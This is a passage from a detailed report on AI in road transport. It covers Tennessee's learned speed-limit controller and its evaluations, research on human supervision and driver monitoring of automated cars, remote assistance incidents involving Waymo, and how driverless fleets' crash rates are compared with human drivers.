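The traffic management centre requires speed matching so that limits can be "easily explained to motorists", but Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it also rules out more exotic ways of dissolving stop-and-go waves. They report that an algorithm based on the theory of such waves resolved nearly 80% of them when it was active on the A12 motorway in the Netherlands. Tennessee may have given up some smoother traffic for signs that make sense to drivers. That seems reasonable, since a driver who sees a 30 mph sign on an open road will probably take the next one less seriously.

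### How often the guards step in

Between March and September 2024, the system made 34,032,683 decisions. At gantries with the standard 70 mph maximum, the policy's choice reached the sign unchanged about 98% of the time. Across all gantries, the share was 81% westbound and 87% eastbound. Most of the difference comes from gantries with a lower maximum, such as the six nearest Nashville on the westbound side. The team had trained the policy as if all gantries were alike, so it picks 70 mph there whenever the road is clear. The guard then caps the speed at the gantry's maximum, a fixed rule that can fully correct this kind of mistake.

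The 98% is less impressive than it sounds because easy decisions dominate the average. On an empty road at night, for example, the right limit is nearly always 70 mph. During the eastbound afternoon peak, the guards changed 13.5% of decisions even at standard gantries. In these figures, a choice made under the mask also counts as the policy's own, so they don't show how often the policy would have broken the 10 mph rule without the mask. Zhang and colleagues treat the rarity of corrections as a sign that the policy copes with the sim-to-real gap. It does show that the limits usually satisfied the operating rules, but not that they were posted early enough to help.

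### From trial to motorway

Before the launch, the team ran the software in an open-loop trial. The software received live sensor data and computed limits, but the signs did not display them. The engineers adjusted the software's guards and repeated the trial until they were satisfied with its behaviour.

Each new version now runs for about a month in a test environment at Vanderbilt. Engineers then run an acceptance test, in which they connect the version to SmartWay, the state's traffic-management software, and compare its responses with a checklist. The state installs the version only after this test. The team had put 16 releases through this process by December 2024, and it keeps a copy of the live system running to spot faults. On the road, SmartWay, rather than a person, checks every limit against the constraints again before posting it.

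### Better warnings than the old rules gave

Before the learned controller was introduced, a rule-based algorithm ran the signs, displaying a limit close to the current traffic speed. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 15 weekday mornings in June 2024, when the learned controller set the limits and the older algorithm processed the same radar data in the background. They used data from 276 cameras, which track individual vehicles along four miles of the road, to reconstruct what a driver would have encountered. Whenever a car slowed below 30 mph between two gantries, they checked whether the first gantry had shown 30 as the car passed.

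The learned controller gave the correct warning 88.6% of the time, compared with 74.4% for the older algorithm, so missed warnings fell from about one in four to one in nine. False warnings were about equally rare for both, at 1.6% and 1.7%, so the improvement did not come from showing 30 more freely.

The measuring instrument mattered almost as much as the algorithm. The learned controller, which uses radar data as input, scored 98% when the researchers judged it by the same radar data, but 88.6% when they judged it by camera data. The radar data averages speeds over 90 seconds and across all lanes, so a brief stop can disappear from both the controller's input and the evaluation. Giving the controller camera data as input raised its camera-measured score to 94%. An agency with money for only one improvement might do well to buy better sensors.

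The researchers also labelled 546 unusual traffic jams by hand, many of them caused by crashes. The learned controller lowered the speed limit within a minute on average, compared with 2.15 minutes for the older algorithm. When the traffic management centre recorded the event, its record began more than nine minutes after the jam did. Some staff now treat a lowered limit at an odd time or place as an alarm and check the nearest camera.

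These results are good evidence that the learned controller warns drivers better than the algorithm it replaced, but the camera test covered only one direction, in the morning. The older algorithm also had to respond to traffic that the learned controller's limits may already have influenced, though this probably made little difference because so many drivers ignored the signs.

A warning also helps only if drivers slow down. Gu and Han (2025), in *Evaluating the Impacts of I-24 Smart Corridor Strategies*, compared traffic speeds with posted limits, using data mostly from before the learned controller took over. Compliance was lowest in the fast lane, and commuters heading into Nashville in the morning complied less than those going home. Compliance was nearly perfect in the slow lane, but this is weak evidence that drivers there obeyed the signs, because the limits follow the traffic and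 a driver stuck in a queue stays under the limit whether or not they have seen it.

### What happened to crashes

Zhang and colleagues report that the crash rate fell by 26%, but their detailed results show almost no change in the total, which went from 42.0 to 42.3 crashes a month. They split crashes by whether the nearest sign was showing a lowered limit or, for the year before the signs existed, would have been. Crashes under lowered limits fell from 18.4 to 15.8 a month, or 14%, while other crashes rose from 23.6 to 26.5 a month, or 12%. The reported 26% appears to be the sum of these two percentages.

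Traffic grew by 6.6%, and if that caused the 12% rise in crashes on the free-flowing road, crashes in slow traffic might have risen by as much without the signs. On that assumption, the signs cut crashes in slow traffic by the larger figure of about 23%, since 0.86 divided by 1.12 is about 0.77. But crashes in queues and on open roads have different causes, so there is no particular reason to expect them to grow at the same rate. The result is clearer for secondary crashes, which happen in the disruption after an earlier crash and fell from 7.2 to 3.6 a month.

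These results provide little evidence about machine learning. They compare the year before the signs went live in June 2023 with the year after, and the learned controller ran the signs for only the last three and a half months of that second year. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Deploying an Artificial Intelligence-based Decision Support System (AI-DSS) with Variable Speed Limits* (2026) nevertheless states that deploying the AI system "led to" the 14% reduction.

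Castro and Barbour separate the phases. The table compares each phase with the average for the same months in earlier years.

| | New signs, June–September 2023 | Rule-based decision software, September 2023–February 2024 | Learned controller, March–December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Primary crashes | 448 → 369 | 827 → 822 | 1,528 → 1,283 |
| Rear-end collisions | 198 → 164 | 359 → 359 | 662 → 510 |
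| Serious-injury crashes | 6 → 4 | 14 → 17 | 27 → 30 |
| Fatal crashes | 2 → 1 | 5 → 3 | 9 → 8 |
| Estimated cost of crashes | −30% | −18% | +14% |

Rear-end collisions fell by 23% with learning and did not fall with written rules, but learning may not be the cause. Crashes had already fallen by 18% in the first phase, before the decision software went live, and the phases cover different seasons. The counts of serious and fatal crashes are also so small that chance could explain the changes. Castro and Barbour attribute the higher cost in the last phase mainly to serious injuries, but three more such crashes, at their figure of $1.25 million each, account for less than $4 million of the $32 million increase.

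A better method is to estimate how many crashes would have happened without the signs. Gu and Han did this using crash records from three other stretches of motorway around Nashville. Interstate 24 had 1,130 rear-end crashes, 14% fewer than the 1,314 they predicted. This is the strongest evidence that the signs prevent crashes, but it isn't evidence about the AI, which Gu and Han say they did not evaluate. They date its deployment to late summer 2025, more than a year after Zhang and colleagues do, perhaps because they mean another part of the software. They also wrongly report an 18% fall in serious-injury crashes, when their own table has 34 such crashes against a prediction of 29.

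Variable limits have produced similar reductions elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues cite a Belgian study that found 18% fewer injury crashes and 20% fewer rear-end collisions, years before anyone used a controller like theirs on a road. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *A Variable Speed Limit System Implemented on a 15-Mile Section of I-95* (2026) reports that fatal and injury crash rates in Virginia fell by 22% and rear-end crash rates by 9%. Much of the benefit in Nashville therefore probably comes from having variable limit signs, rather than from the controller that sets them.

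Even the raw counts are uncertain. Over about five months, the traffic centre's database contained only 56% of the crashes that the cameras detected, and the police-report database contained 45%. More than a third were in neither. Castro and Barbour also found that the centre recorded a larger share of events after the signs went live. Better recording makes crashes appear to rise, so comparisons using the centre's records may understate the benefit. The result also depends on which crashes are counted. In the first year, the state reported an 8.5% fall in crashes that injured or killed someone, according to Roads & Bridges' *Tennessee DOT Smart Corridor Sees Decline in Crashes* (2024).

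### Minutes and money

The signs may also have made trips longer. Gu and Han found that the average westbound rush-hour trip took 26.1 minutes in the year to June 2022 and 29.7 the year after. In the two years with the signs, it took 32.5 minutes and then 31.4. The signs appear to have added four minutes to the average trip if the two years before are compared with the two years after. But trips were already getting longer. If they had continued to lengthen by 3.6 minutes a year, they would have reached almost 37 minutes, and the signs would have saved time. Four yearly averages are too few to show which interpretation is right. Congestion now also starts 20 to 30 minutes earlier and lasts longer, and Gu and Han think the system's cautious settings are the likely cause. If they are right, commuters are losing time because of the road authority's caution, and some of them might not agree to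 that.

Estimates of the return on the whole project differ widely for similar reasons. Castro and Barbour calculated benefits of $4.98 for every dollar spent, and Gu and Han calculated $1.13. The first estimate includes $29.8 million a year in avoided crash costs. Of that, $13.2 million is the value of one avoided death, based on a fall in fatal crashes from about nine a year to eight. Gu and Han left out deaths because there were too few to support any conclusion. They also assumed a shorter life for the equipment and gave future benefits less weight.

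### Advice in the control room

The speed-limit controller sets speed limits automatically within its guards. Other parts of the same software can only recommend changes to traffic-signal plans and diversion routes, and a technician at the traffic management centre decides whether to accept them.

Castro and Barbour say the software must work out what the operator should do and also "get the operator to do it". They therefore count it as a success if technicians seldom change or ignore a suggestion. Their evidence is thin because it comes from interviews with four members of staff. The technicians said they routinely received the response they would have expected, and Castro and Barbour infer that they seldom changed or ignored one. Technicians might seldom change suggestions because the advice is good, or because they have stopped checking it. Staff also thought that clearing an incident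 took as long as before, but the database shows a fall from 333 to 267 minutes.

Diversion advice can go wrong even when each suggestion is sensible. Castro and Barbour describe an earlier system on Long Island, New York, that balanced traffic between an expressway and parallel roads. When the software sent drivers to an emptier road, that road filled up and the expressway cleared, so the software next suggested sending them back. The swings were so severe that engineers had to correct them before the evaluation could continue. An operator who gets opposite instructions two minutes apart will reasonably stop trusting either. Tennessee's diversion function was not ready in time for its evaluation. Castro and Barbour also dropped a planned measure of traffic on the parallel roads, so the effect on people who live or drive there is unknown.

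### Traffic signals and the people they leave out

Signal timing affects more kinds of road user than a motorway speed limit does. Boston uses Google's Green Light, which only makes proposals, and the city's engineers can reject any of them. Tennessee has installed new signal equipment, detectors and timing plans in four cities along Interstate 24. It plans to add adaptive signals, which adjust themselves to traffic, in a later phase. Gu and Han's evaluation of the new equipment shows what a city would need to measure before letting a learned policy control its signals, although it doesn't test AI itself.

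A study compared crashes before and after the upgrade at 127 junctions. Rear-end crashes fell from 8.0 to 6.3 a year per junction in Nashville and from 11.9 to 7.7 in Murfreesboro. But only 20 of Murfreesboro's 43 junctions had fewer crashes overall, so a minority of junctions must account for most of the city's improvement. In La Vergne, only one junction in seven improved.

The comparison covers three types of collision between vehicles (head-on, rear-end and sideswipe) and does not report outcomes for pedestrians or bus passengers separately. Gu and Han also had no access to the signal plans or to counts of turning vehicles, so they could not tell whether drivers on side streets now wait longer. A learned policy that kept the main road moving by making pedestrians wait longer to cross could do very well in an evaluation like this one.

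## Studies of human supervision

People who supervise cars may stop checking the software, as the technicians in Tennessee's traffic centre may have done, and they may have only seconds to act when it makes a mistake. Researchers study these supervisors mostly in simulators, where they can safely make the automation fail on purpose and time the response. The drawback is that participants usually expect something to go wrong.

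### Three jobs

The driver of a Level 2 car supervises it throughout the trip. Suppose the software fails to detect a motorcycle in the next lane, and the car starts to drift towards it. No alarm sounds, because the software hasn't detected the danger. Researchers call this a silent failure. The driver has to see the motorcycle, notice the drift, decide that the car won't correct itself, and steer. That decision takes time, because at first the drift looks the same whether or not the car is about to correct itself. A Level 3 car does send a takeover request, but its driver may have been reading, and first has to look up and work out what is happening.

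Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that a remote assistant starts watching the road only when a driverless car sends a specific question. After answering it, the assistant takes a request from another car. The main difficulty is therefore understanding an unfamiliar street within seconds through cameras, rather than staying alert through hours of uneventful driving.

A safety driver sits at the wheel of a test vehicle, monitors the software and takes over when its driving becomes dangerous. Each intervention protects people on the road and gives engineers data to study afterwards. *Identification and Classification of Human Performance related Challenges during Remote Driving* (2025) uses such data to track people learning to drive a vehicle remotely. It reports that safety drivers intervened significantly more often while the remote drivers had less than 200 kilometres of experience.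 Intervention counts are an imperfect measure of driving performance, because an inattentive safety driver also intervenes less often.

### Seconds to take over

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how people take back control. They measure takeover time from the request to the driver's first conscious input, usually turning the steering wheel by more than 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way. An earlier analysis of 520 cases, which they cite, found an average of 2.72 seconds, long enough for a car at 120 km/h to cover about 90 metres. The averages of individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

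Some of this variation comes from traffic, distraction and the driver's age. In one experiment in the review, young drivers with nothing else to do took 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds. In another experiment, older drivers who had been reading took 4.33 seconds on average, and younger ones took 3.61.

Averages can mislead a designer because takeover times usually have a long tail of slow responses. The older readers' times had a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. A log-normal curve, a common model for such data, with the same average and standard deviation puts about one driver in 80 beyond ten seconds, compared with about one in 1,000 for a symmetrical bell curve.

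Giving everybody far more time is not a complete answer either. Liang and colleagues found that takeovers improve when drivers have more time than they need, but get worse again when the warning comes much too early. A driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may take the request for a false alarm. The review therefore proposes a warning time that adapts to the driver and the traffic:

time allowed = predicted takeover time + buffer

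The car would have to predict a particular driver's takeover time at a particular moment, and a wrong prediction matters most for the drivers who are slowest to take over.

A driver can respond quickly but badly, for example by turning the wheel within two seconds but steering into the wrong lane. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) describes takeover time as only one stage of the transition, since drivers must also rebuild their understanding of the traffic.

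Takeover times measured in the laboratory may not match those on the road. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of only 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. Those drivers may have been more alert or more experienced than the volunteers in simulators, so the figure doesn't show that ordinary owners would be as fast. Simulator participants also have the advantage of recent practice. In the experiment for *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each person had a ten-minute practice drive and then nine takeovers, while an owner might go weeks without one.

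Experiments on silent failures have the same weakness. For *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), researchers programmed a simulated Level 2 car to head for a collision with a motorcycle in every automated trial, and told participants beforehand that the system might cause collisions and that they would need to intervene. This is a fair test of whether a warned driver can prevent a crash, but not of whether a driver would still be watching the road after a month of commuting without a failure.

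### Why better software can mean worse supervision

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent 29 volunteers a Volvo with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system, for four weeks to study their driving (Electronics360). According to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*, all three groups of volunteers ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices more often with Pilot Assist than without it. The volunteers were distracted around 30% of the time (The Washington Times, 2024).

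In two of the groups, distraction with the system on was more common in the second half of the month. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation* reports that distraction was high from the start in the third group, who drove a lot on highways, where the system works best. Drivers may tend to switch the system on when the road is easy, which could explain part of the difference between assisted and unassisted driving but would not readily explain why distraction grew.

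Trust is a likely reason. In the simulator study *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (2026), people who trusted the automation more paid less attention to monitoring it. That is sensible behaviour towards most machines, since nobody watches a reliable washing machine. The trouble is that a Level 2 car still depends on the watching. Its safety comes from two factors:

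mistakes that get through = mistakes the car makes × share the driver misses

Suppose a car makes a dangerous mistake every 100 kilometres and its driver misses 1% of them, so one gets through every 10,000 kilometres. An update then makes mistakes ten times rarer, and the driver pays less attention. If the driver now misses 15% of mistakes, one gets through about every 6,700 kilometres and driving has become more dangerous, but if the driver misses only 5%, one gets through every 20,000 kilometres and driving has become safer. The Volvo study shows that drivers pay less attention, but it did not measure how many of the car's mistakes they missed, so its results can't show which case is more realistic.

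### What driver monitoring achieves

Carmakers try to keep the second factor low by monitoring the driver. Some systems measure force on the steering wheel, while others use a camera to follow the head or eyes. A driver who seems inattentive gets escalating warnings, and Tesla's Autopilot eventually locks the driver out. Malay Mail (2024) summarises a second IIHS study, in which 14 people drove more than 19,300 kilometres with Autopilot and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, about one every five kilometres. The drivers responded in about three seconds on average, usually by nudging the wheel, and this mostly stopped the warnings from escalating.

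Drivers responded promptly to the monitoring, but many learned to nudge the wheel and carry on with what they were doing. Electronics360 quotes the institute's president, David Harkey, as saying that if drivers learn that attention means nudging the wheel, "that's exactly what they'll do." The nudge is a proxy for attention, and drivers could satisfy it without paying attention, a problem similar to the one with average speed in the simulation of cars on the ramp.

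Cameras that monitor the driver are harder to fool. To rate them, IIHS engineers cover the lens, hide the driver's face, look down, and take their hands off the wheel. For hands-free systems, they also hold a foam block about the size of a phone. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* found that no system did well in every category, but at least one did well in each category, so better designs were already available.

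Another approach is to give the driver something to do. Some cars let the driver make small steering corrections without switching the system off. Their owners were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, according to IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, though what drivers say may differ from what they do. *From Awareness to Intent* (2026) tested a different aid, displays meant to help drivers anticipate hazards when the automation fails without warning. Its statistical models suggest that the displays affected takeovers indirectly, by making drivers more aware of the situation.

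In January 2026 a working party of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, which writes international vehicle rules, endorsed rules that allow driver-supervised systems to do more. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026) explains that a car may now start a manoeuvre such as overtaking without the driver's explicit confirmation. Drivers may take their hands off the wheel on motorways but must keep them on it on all other roads, including city streets. The system checks that the driver is looking ahead.

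The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group in Brussels, warns of an "automation paradox", in which more capable systems make drivers less attentive. It points out that the driver remains legally responsible for what the car does, and that eye-tracking can't show whether someone who is looking at the road is thinking about it. The council also wants an EU agency to investigate crashes involving these systems, and an end to names like "Full Self-Driving" for cars that need supervision.

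The Volvo and Tesla studies support the council's worry about attention, but they do not show that the new rules will cause more crashes. A gaze check is also stricter than a sensor that requires only a nudge of the steering wheel. The demand for an agency seems the strongest objection, because without central crash reports Europe would have trouble finding out whether the council is right.

### One assistant, several cars

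A company saves money on remote assistance only if one person can help many cars. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) tested how many cars one person could help at once. In their simulator, driverless cars reached roadworks on a motorway and needed a route through. Twenty-three participants, none with experience of the job, received between one and four requests at the same moment and had two minutes to resolve them all.

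Participants rated their workload at 5.5 on a 20-point scale when handling one request, 7.8 with two at once, 8.9 with three and 9.5 with four. As the number of requests rose, they also left more unresolved, and stopped cars waited longer for attention. The researchers had concluded from early trials that handling four at once was highly demanding.

The method of helping made about as much difference as the number of cars. Participants drew a path with the mouse, placed a row of points for the car to follow, or picked one of the paths the car suggested. Workload averaged 9.7 for drawing, 8.0 for points and 6.1 for picking, and stopped cars also waited the shortest time with picking. But picking works only if the car can still suggest a usable path. The experiment left out transmission delays, and the participants, whose average age was 24, did each combination once. Trained staff would probably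 use the tools better than these participants did, but a bad connection would probably make the task harder.

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) looked for ways to help people notice hazards. Eighteen participants monitored an automated car or a drone on three large screens. After about ten seconds, up to three other vehicles converged on it from 50 metres away at 15 metres per second, leaving little more than three seconds before they reached it. In some trials, a vest vibrated on the side the danger came from. Participants reported better awareness with the vest, with or without the screens, than with the screens alone, and no higher workload. Monitoring the drone was harder than monitoring the car.

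The vest is promising for hazards that a computer has already located, but in a silent failure there would be no signal to send to it. The participants also rated their own awareness. The paper cites an earlier comparison in which this questionnaire was more closely related to confidence than to accurate knowledge, so a supervisor could report high awareness and still be wrong.

### The school bus in Austin

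At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out, so the law required traffic to stop. An empty Waymo car was approaching from the opposite direction. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) has published a preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), which gives this sequence:

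1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three passenger vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo car sent its remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another vehicle passed the bus, in the lane to the right of the Waymo car.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the vehicle behind it did the same.

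Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and there was no crash. The board had not determined the cause when it published this account. It is investigating the case along with others in which Waymo cars passed school buses in Austin. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that in November the US road-safety regulator began to examine whether Waymo's recall had fixed the wider problem.

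The car had stopped as the law required, but the human assistant's wrong answer led it to break the law. The published account does not explain the error, and the remedy would depend on the cause. The assistant may have seen an unclear or outdated image, misread the question, or taken the passing traffic as a sign that the bus was about to leave.

### What seven companies told a senator

In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox about their remote assistants. According to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), none of them disclosed how often people help the cars. The companies were more forthcoming about how long a signal takes to travel one way between car and assistant. A dash in the table means that the report has no figure.

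| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US centres | 150 ms | – |
| Waymo, centres abroad | 250 ms | – |
| Nuro | 200 ms | – |
| Motional | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | – |
| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

At 30 miles an hour, a car travels 3.4 metres in 250 milliseconds. That delay would matter to a remote driver, and the senator's office cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Most of these companies do not allow remote driving, but Tesla does as a last resort, at up to 10 miles an hour. When someone is advising a car that has stopped, as in Austin, giving the right answer matters more than a 250-millisecond delay.

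The office also criticises Waymo for employing assistants in the Philippines with Philippine driving licences. This is a reasonable concern because traffic laws differ, but the assistant in the Austin case was in Michigan. Fatigue also deserves attention. Aurora (2026) told the senator that its assistants work 12-hour shifts, while Tesla's do about seven and a half hours of active work.

Waymo replied in a letter to the senator that its assistants give advice and never drive. About 70 are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. The company said the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before a person answers. It withheld the number of requests as a trade secret and argued that the raw number is a poor measure of how well the cars drive.

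Waymo's staffing limits how much human help its cars can get. Seventy people on duty around the clock provide about 42 million seconds of work a week, and the cars make about 400,000 trips a week. That is at most 106 seconds per trip, including time assistants spend waiting or on other tasks, which is too little for them to be driving the cars remotely. But an answer that takes a few seconds can decide whether a car passes a school bus, so it would be useful to know how often assistants answer and how often they are wrong.

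All seven companies said that their cars ignore dangerous advice. Markey's office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this, and the case does seem to expose a gap. A car can check a suggested path against its own sensors and refuse to drive into a cyclist, but it is much harder for the car to check the answer to a question it sent because its software was unsure.

Suppose the software puts the chance that the bus's signals are active at 70%, and assistants answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. After a "No", the chance falls to

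(0.7 × 0.01) / (0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.99) ≈ 2.3%

A car that acts on the more likely possibility will drive on. But if passing a bus that is loading children is 1,000 times as bad as waiting needlessly, a 2.3% risk is about 23 times the level at which the car should wait or ask a second person. These numbers are invented, and Waymo has not published how its software weighs an assistant's answer. The example shows that an assistant who is nearly always right may not be enough when one possible error is much worse than the other.

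### Many requests at once

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and the traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a human assistant to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and that the delays added to congestion on some streets.

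Waymo (2026) gave the California Public Utilities Commission a fuller account. A car that has requested confirmation waits until somebody answers. This caused no notable trouble in the first hours, but at about 5 pm requests rose well above their usual number and answers slowed. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo cautions that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, so the total overstates the effect of the confirmation requests.

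The city's account is harsher. SFCTA (2026), the county transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had cut the power. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure appears to count stops rather than cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

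Such a backlog can form quickly. If 70 assistants each need half a minute per request, together they can answer 140 a minute. Cars hardly wait at 130 requests a minute, but at 150 the queue grows by ten a minute, and after half an hour 300 cars are waiting for more than two minutes each. A small staff is enough on a normal day because cars run into difficulties at different times, but a power cut gives hundreds of them the same difficulty at once. Stanford CIS, a law-school research centre, points out that some waiting robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant who helps each car separately may not clear the jam.

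The driving software mostly did what Waymo had designed it to do. Phil Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalled cars looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller. It says they had worked in smaller outages, but they caused an obstruction when hundreds of cars made them.

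Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in requests about dark signals, and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. Both should help in the next power cut, but an earthquake would also prompt requests about rubble, closed streets and people in the road. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to tell the city when it would have the capacity to respond faster. California has since passed a law that requires stronger operator support from 2028 and allows fines of up to $10,000 when a driverless car obstructs emergency responders for more than 30 minutes (IBTimes UK, *California Robotaxi Law 2028*, 2026).

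## Crash statistics of driverless fleets

A fleet's crash record reflects the combined performance of the driving software, the remote assistants and the company's procedures. The record means little unless it is compared with that of human drivers, and much of the argument about whether driverless cars are safe is about how to make that comparison fairly.

### Waymo against the average driver

The largest comparison with human drivers comes from Waymo itself. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver: 92.1 million in Phoenix, 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area, 67.1 million in Los Angeles, 21.1 million in Austin and 8.6 million in Atlanta. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault.

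| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals show how much chance could have affected each result. They are calculated from the published figures, assuming the human rate is known exactly. The top row has the widest interval because it is based on about three crashes, compared with the 58 that average drivers would have had.

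Nearly half of the reduction in injury crashes comes from intersections, where Waymo's cars had 15 and average drivers would have had 404. The cars did least well in front-to-rear crashes, with 88 compared with the 169 that average drivers would have had. Injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93%, with cyclists by 86% and with motorcyclists by 82%.

Waymo's own researchers did this analysis, which is a reason for caution. They have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Anyone can download the crash list and the mileage and repeat the calculation, although the mileage figures come from Waymo.

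### The federal crash reports

The crash list comes from reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, under its 2021 *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. The order covers certain crashes in which an automated driving system (ADS), or a Level 2 system that a driver supervises, was on at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash. At first, almost any physical contact counted. Since June 2025, a crash that only damages property has counted only if the damage exceeds a minimum threshold.

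The regulator wanted the reports mainly for finding defects, so they make poor statistics. Companies don't have to report how far their cars drive, so incident counts can mislead. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) counts 537 incidents with injury or property damage in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, and classifies the trend as increasing. But Waymo, which files about two thirds of the reports, roughly tripled its driverless mileage between those years.

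*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that Waymo enters "None" as the operator of a driverless car in crash reports, while its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator. Selecting "None" for 2021 to 2024 therefore returns 455 Waymo crashes and one other. Towing is a poor sign of severity, because companies tow cars that cannot restart their automation even when the damage is slight. The automated car was the only vehicle towed in 791 crashes, while the other vehicle was towed in 159.

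Companies describe their own crashes and may black out parts of the text. TechSpot notes that Tesla's reports are heavily redacted. Consumer Reports, a US consumer organisation, welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the 2025 version drops some reporting and does little about companies that underreport. Waymo says that it reports every crash it knows of, and that its cars' sensors make it unlikely to miss a crash that injures someone.

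### A second opinion

In July 2026, three IIHS researchers published their own comparison, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), based on the federal reports for July 2021 to December 2024. They reduced 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents, read the descriptions and excluded a quarter, mostly because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road or there had been no real crash. For each remaining incident, they judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors and no well-known company name on it. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22% of these incidents.

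Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million. Human drivers in the same urban areas had 4.06 per million, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with an interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, and only 35% lower in San Francisco, where the interval, based on 25 crashes, was 4% to 58%. In Austin it was 3% higher, based on two crashes.

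The study used Waymo's mileage figures, though its judgements were independent of the company. Teoh and Kidd had also earlier helped Waymo's researchers write a checklist for such comparisons. It is still useful that people outside the company read every description and reached a similar conclusion.

### How much depends on the benchmark

A fair benchmark needs the same roads, the same definition of a crash and some correction for crashes that people never report. The table shows the result of Teoh and colleagues recalculated with one choice changed at a time.

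| Choice | Waymo's crash rate compared with people's |
|---|---|
| As published | 68% lower |
| Leave out the "maybe" cases | 88% lower |
| Include every reported crash, however slight | 83% higher |
| Weight the human rates by where Waymo drove | 67% lower |
| Count human crashes instead of vehicles in crashes | 44% lower |

The definition of a crash matters most. Waymo's federal reports include scraped bumpers, which human drivers usually don't report. The last row shows an easy mistake, which is to count crashes instead of vehicles when calculating the human rate. US police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, and a fleet's rate counts each of its vehicles that crashes.

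Unreported crashes require a correction in the other direction. NHTSA estimates that about 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the human injury rate by 0.68. Without this step, the human rate in its comparison would be 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction 74% instead of 82%. The estimate is national, and Waymo acknowledges that reporting may differ between cities.

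The choice of roads can matter even more. For San Francisco, Waymo puts the human injury-crash rate at 6.71 per million miles, and Teoh and colleagues put it at 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for less than a third of the gap in ratio terms. Most of the rest probably comes from geography. Waymo weights its benchmark towards the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, many of them dense and risky, while Teoh and colleagues use the whole urban area, including Oakland. Waymo's latest San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% lower than its own benchmark and 47% lower than that of Teoh and colleagues.

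Waymo's choice seems better for judging its cars on the streets they use, since a driverless trip through the city centre replaces another trip there. But much of the 90% figure depends on a model of where people crash. Neither benchmark adjusts for the time of day, because the data on human mileage don't record it.

### Evidence from insurance claims

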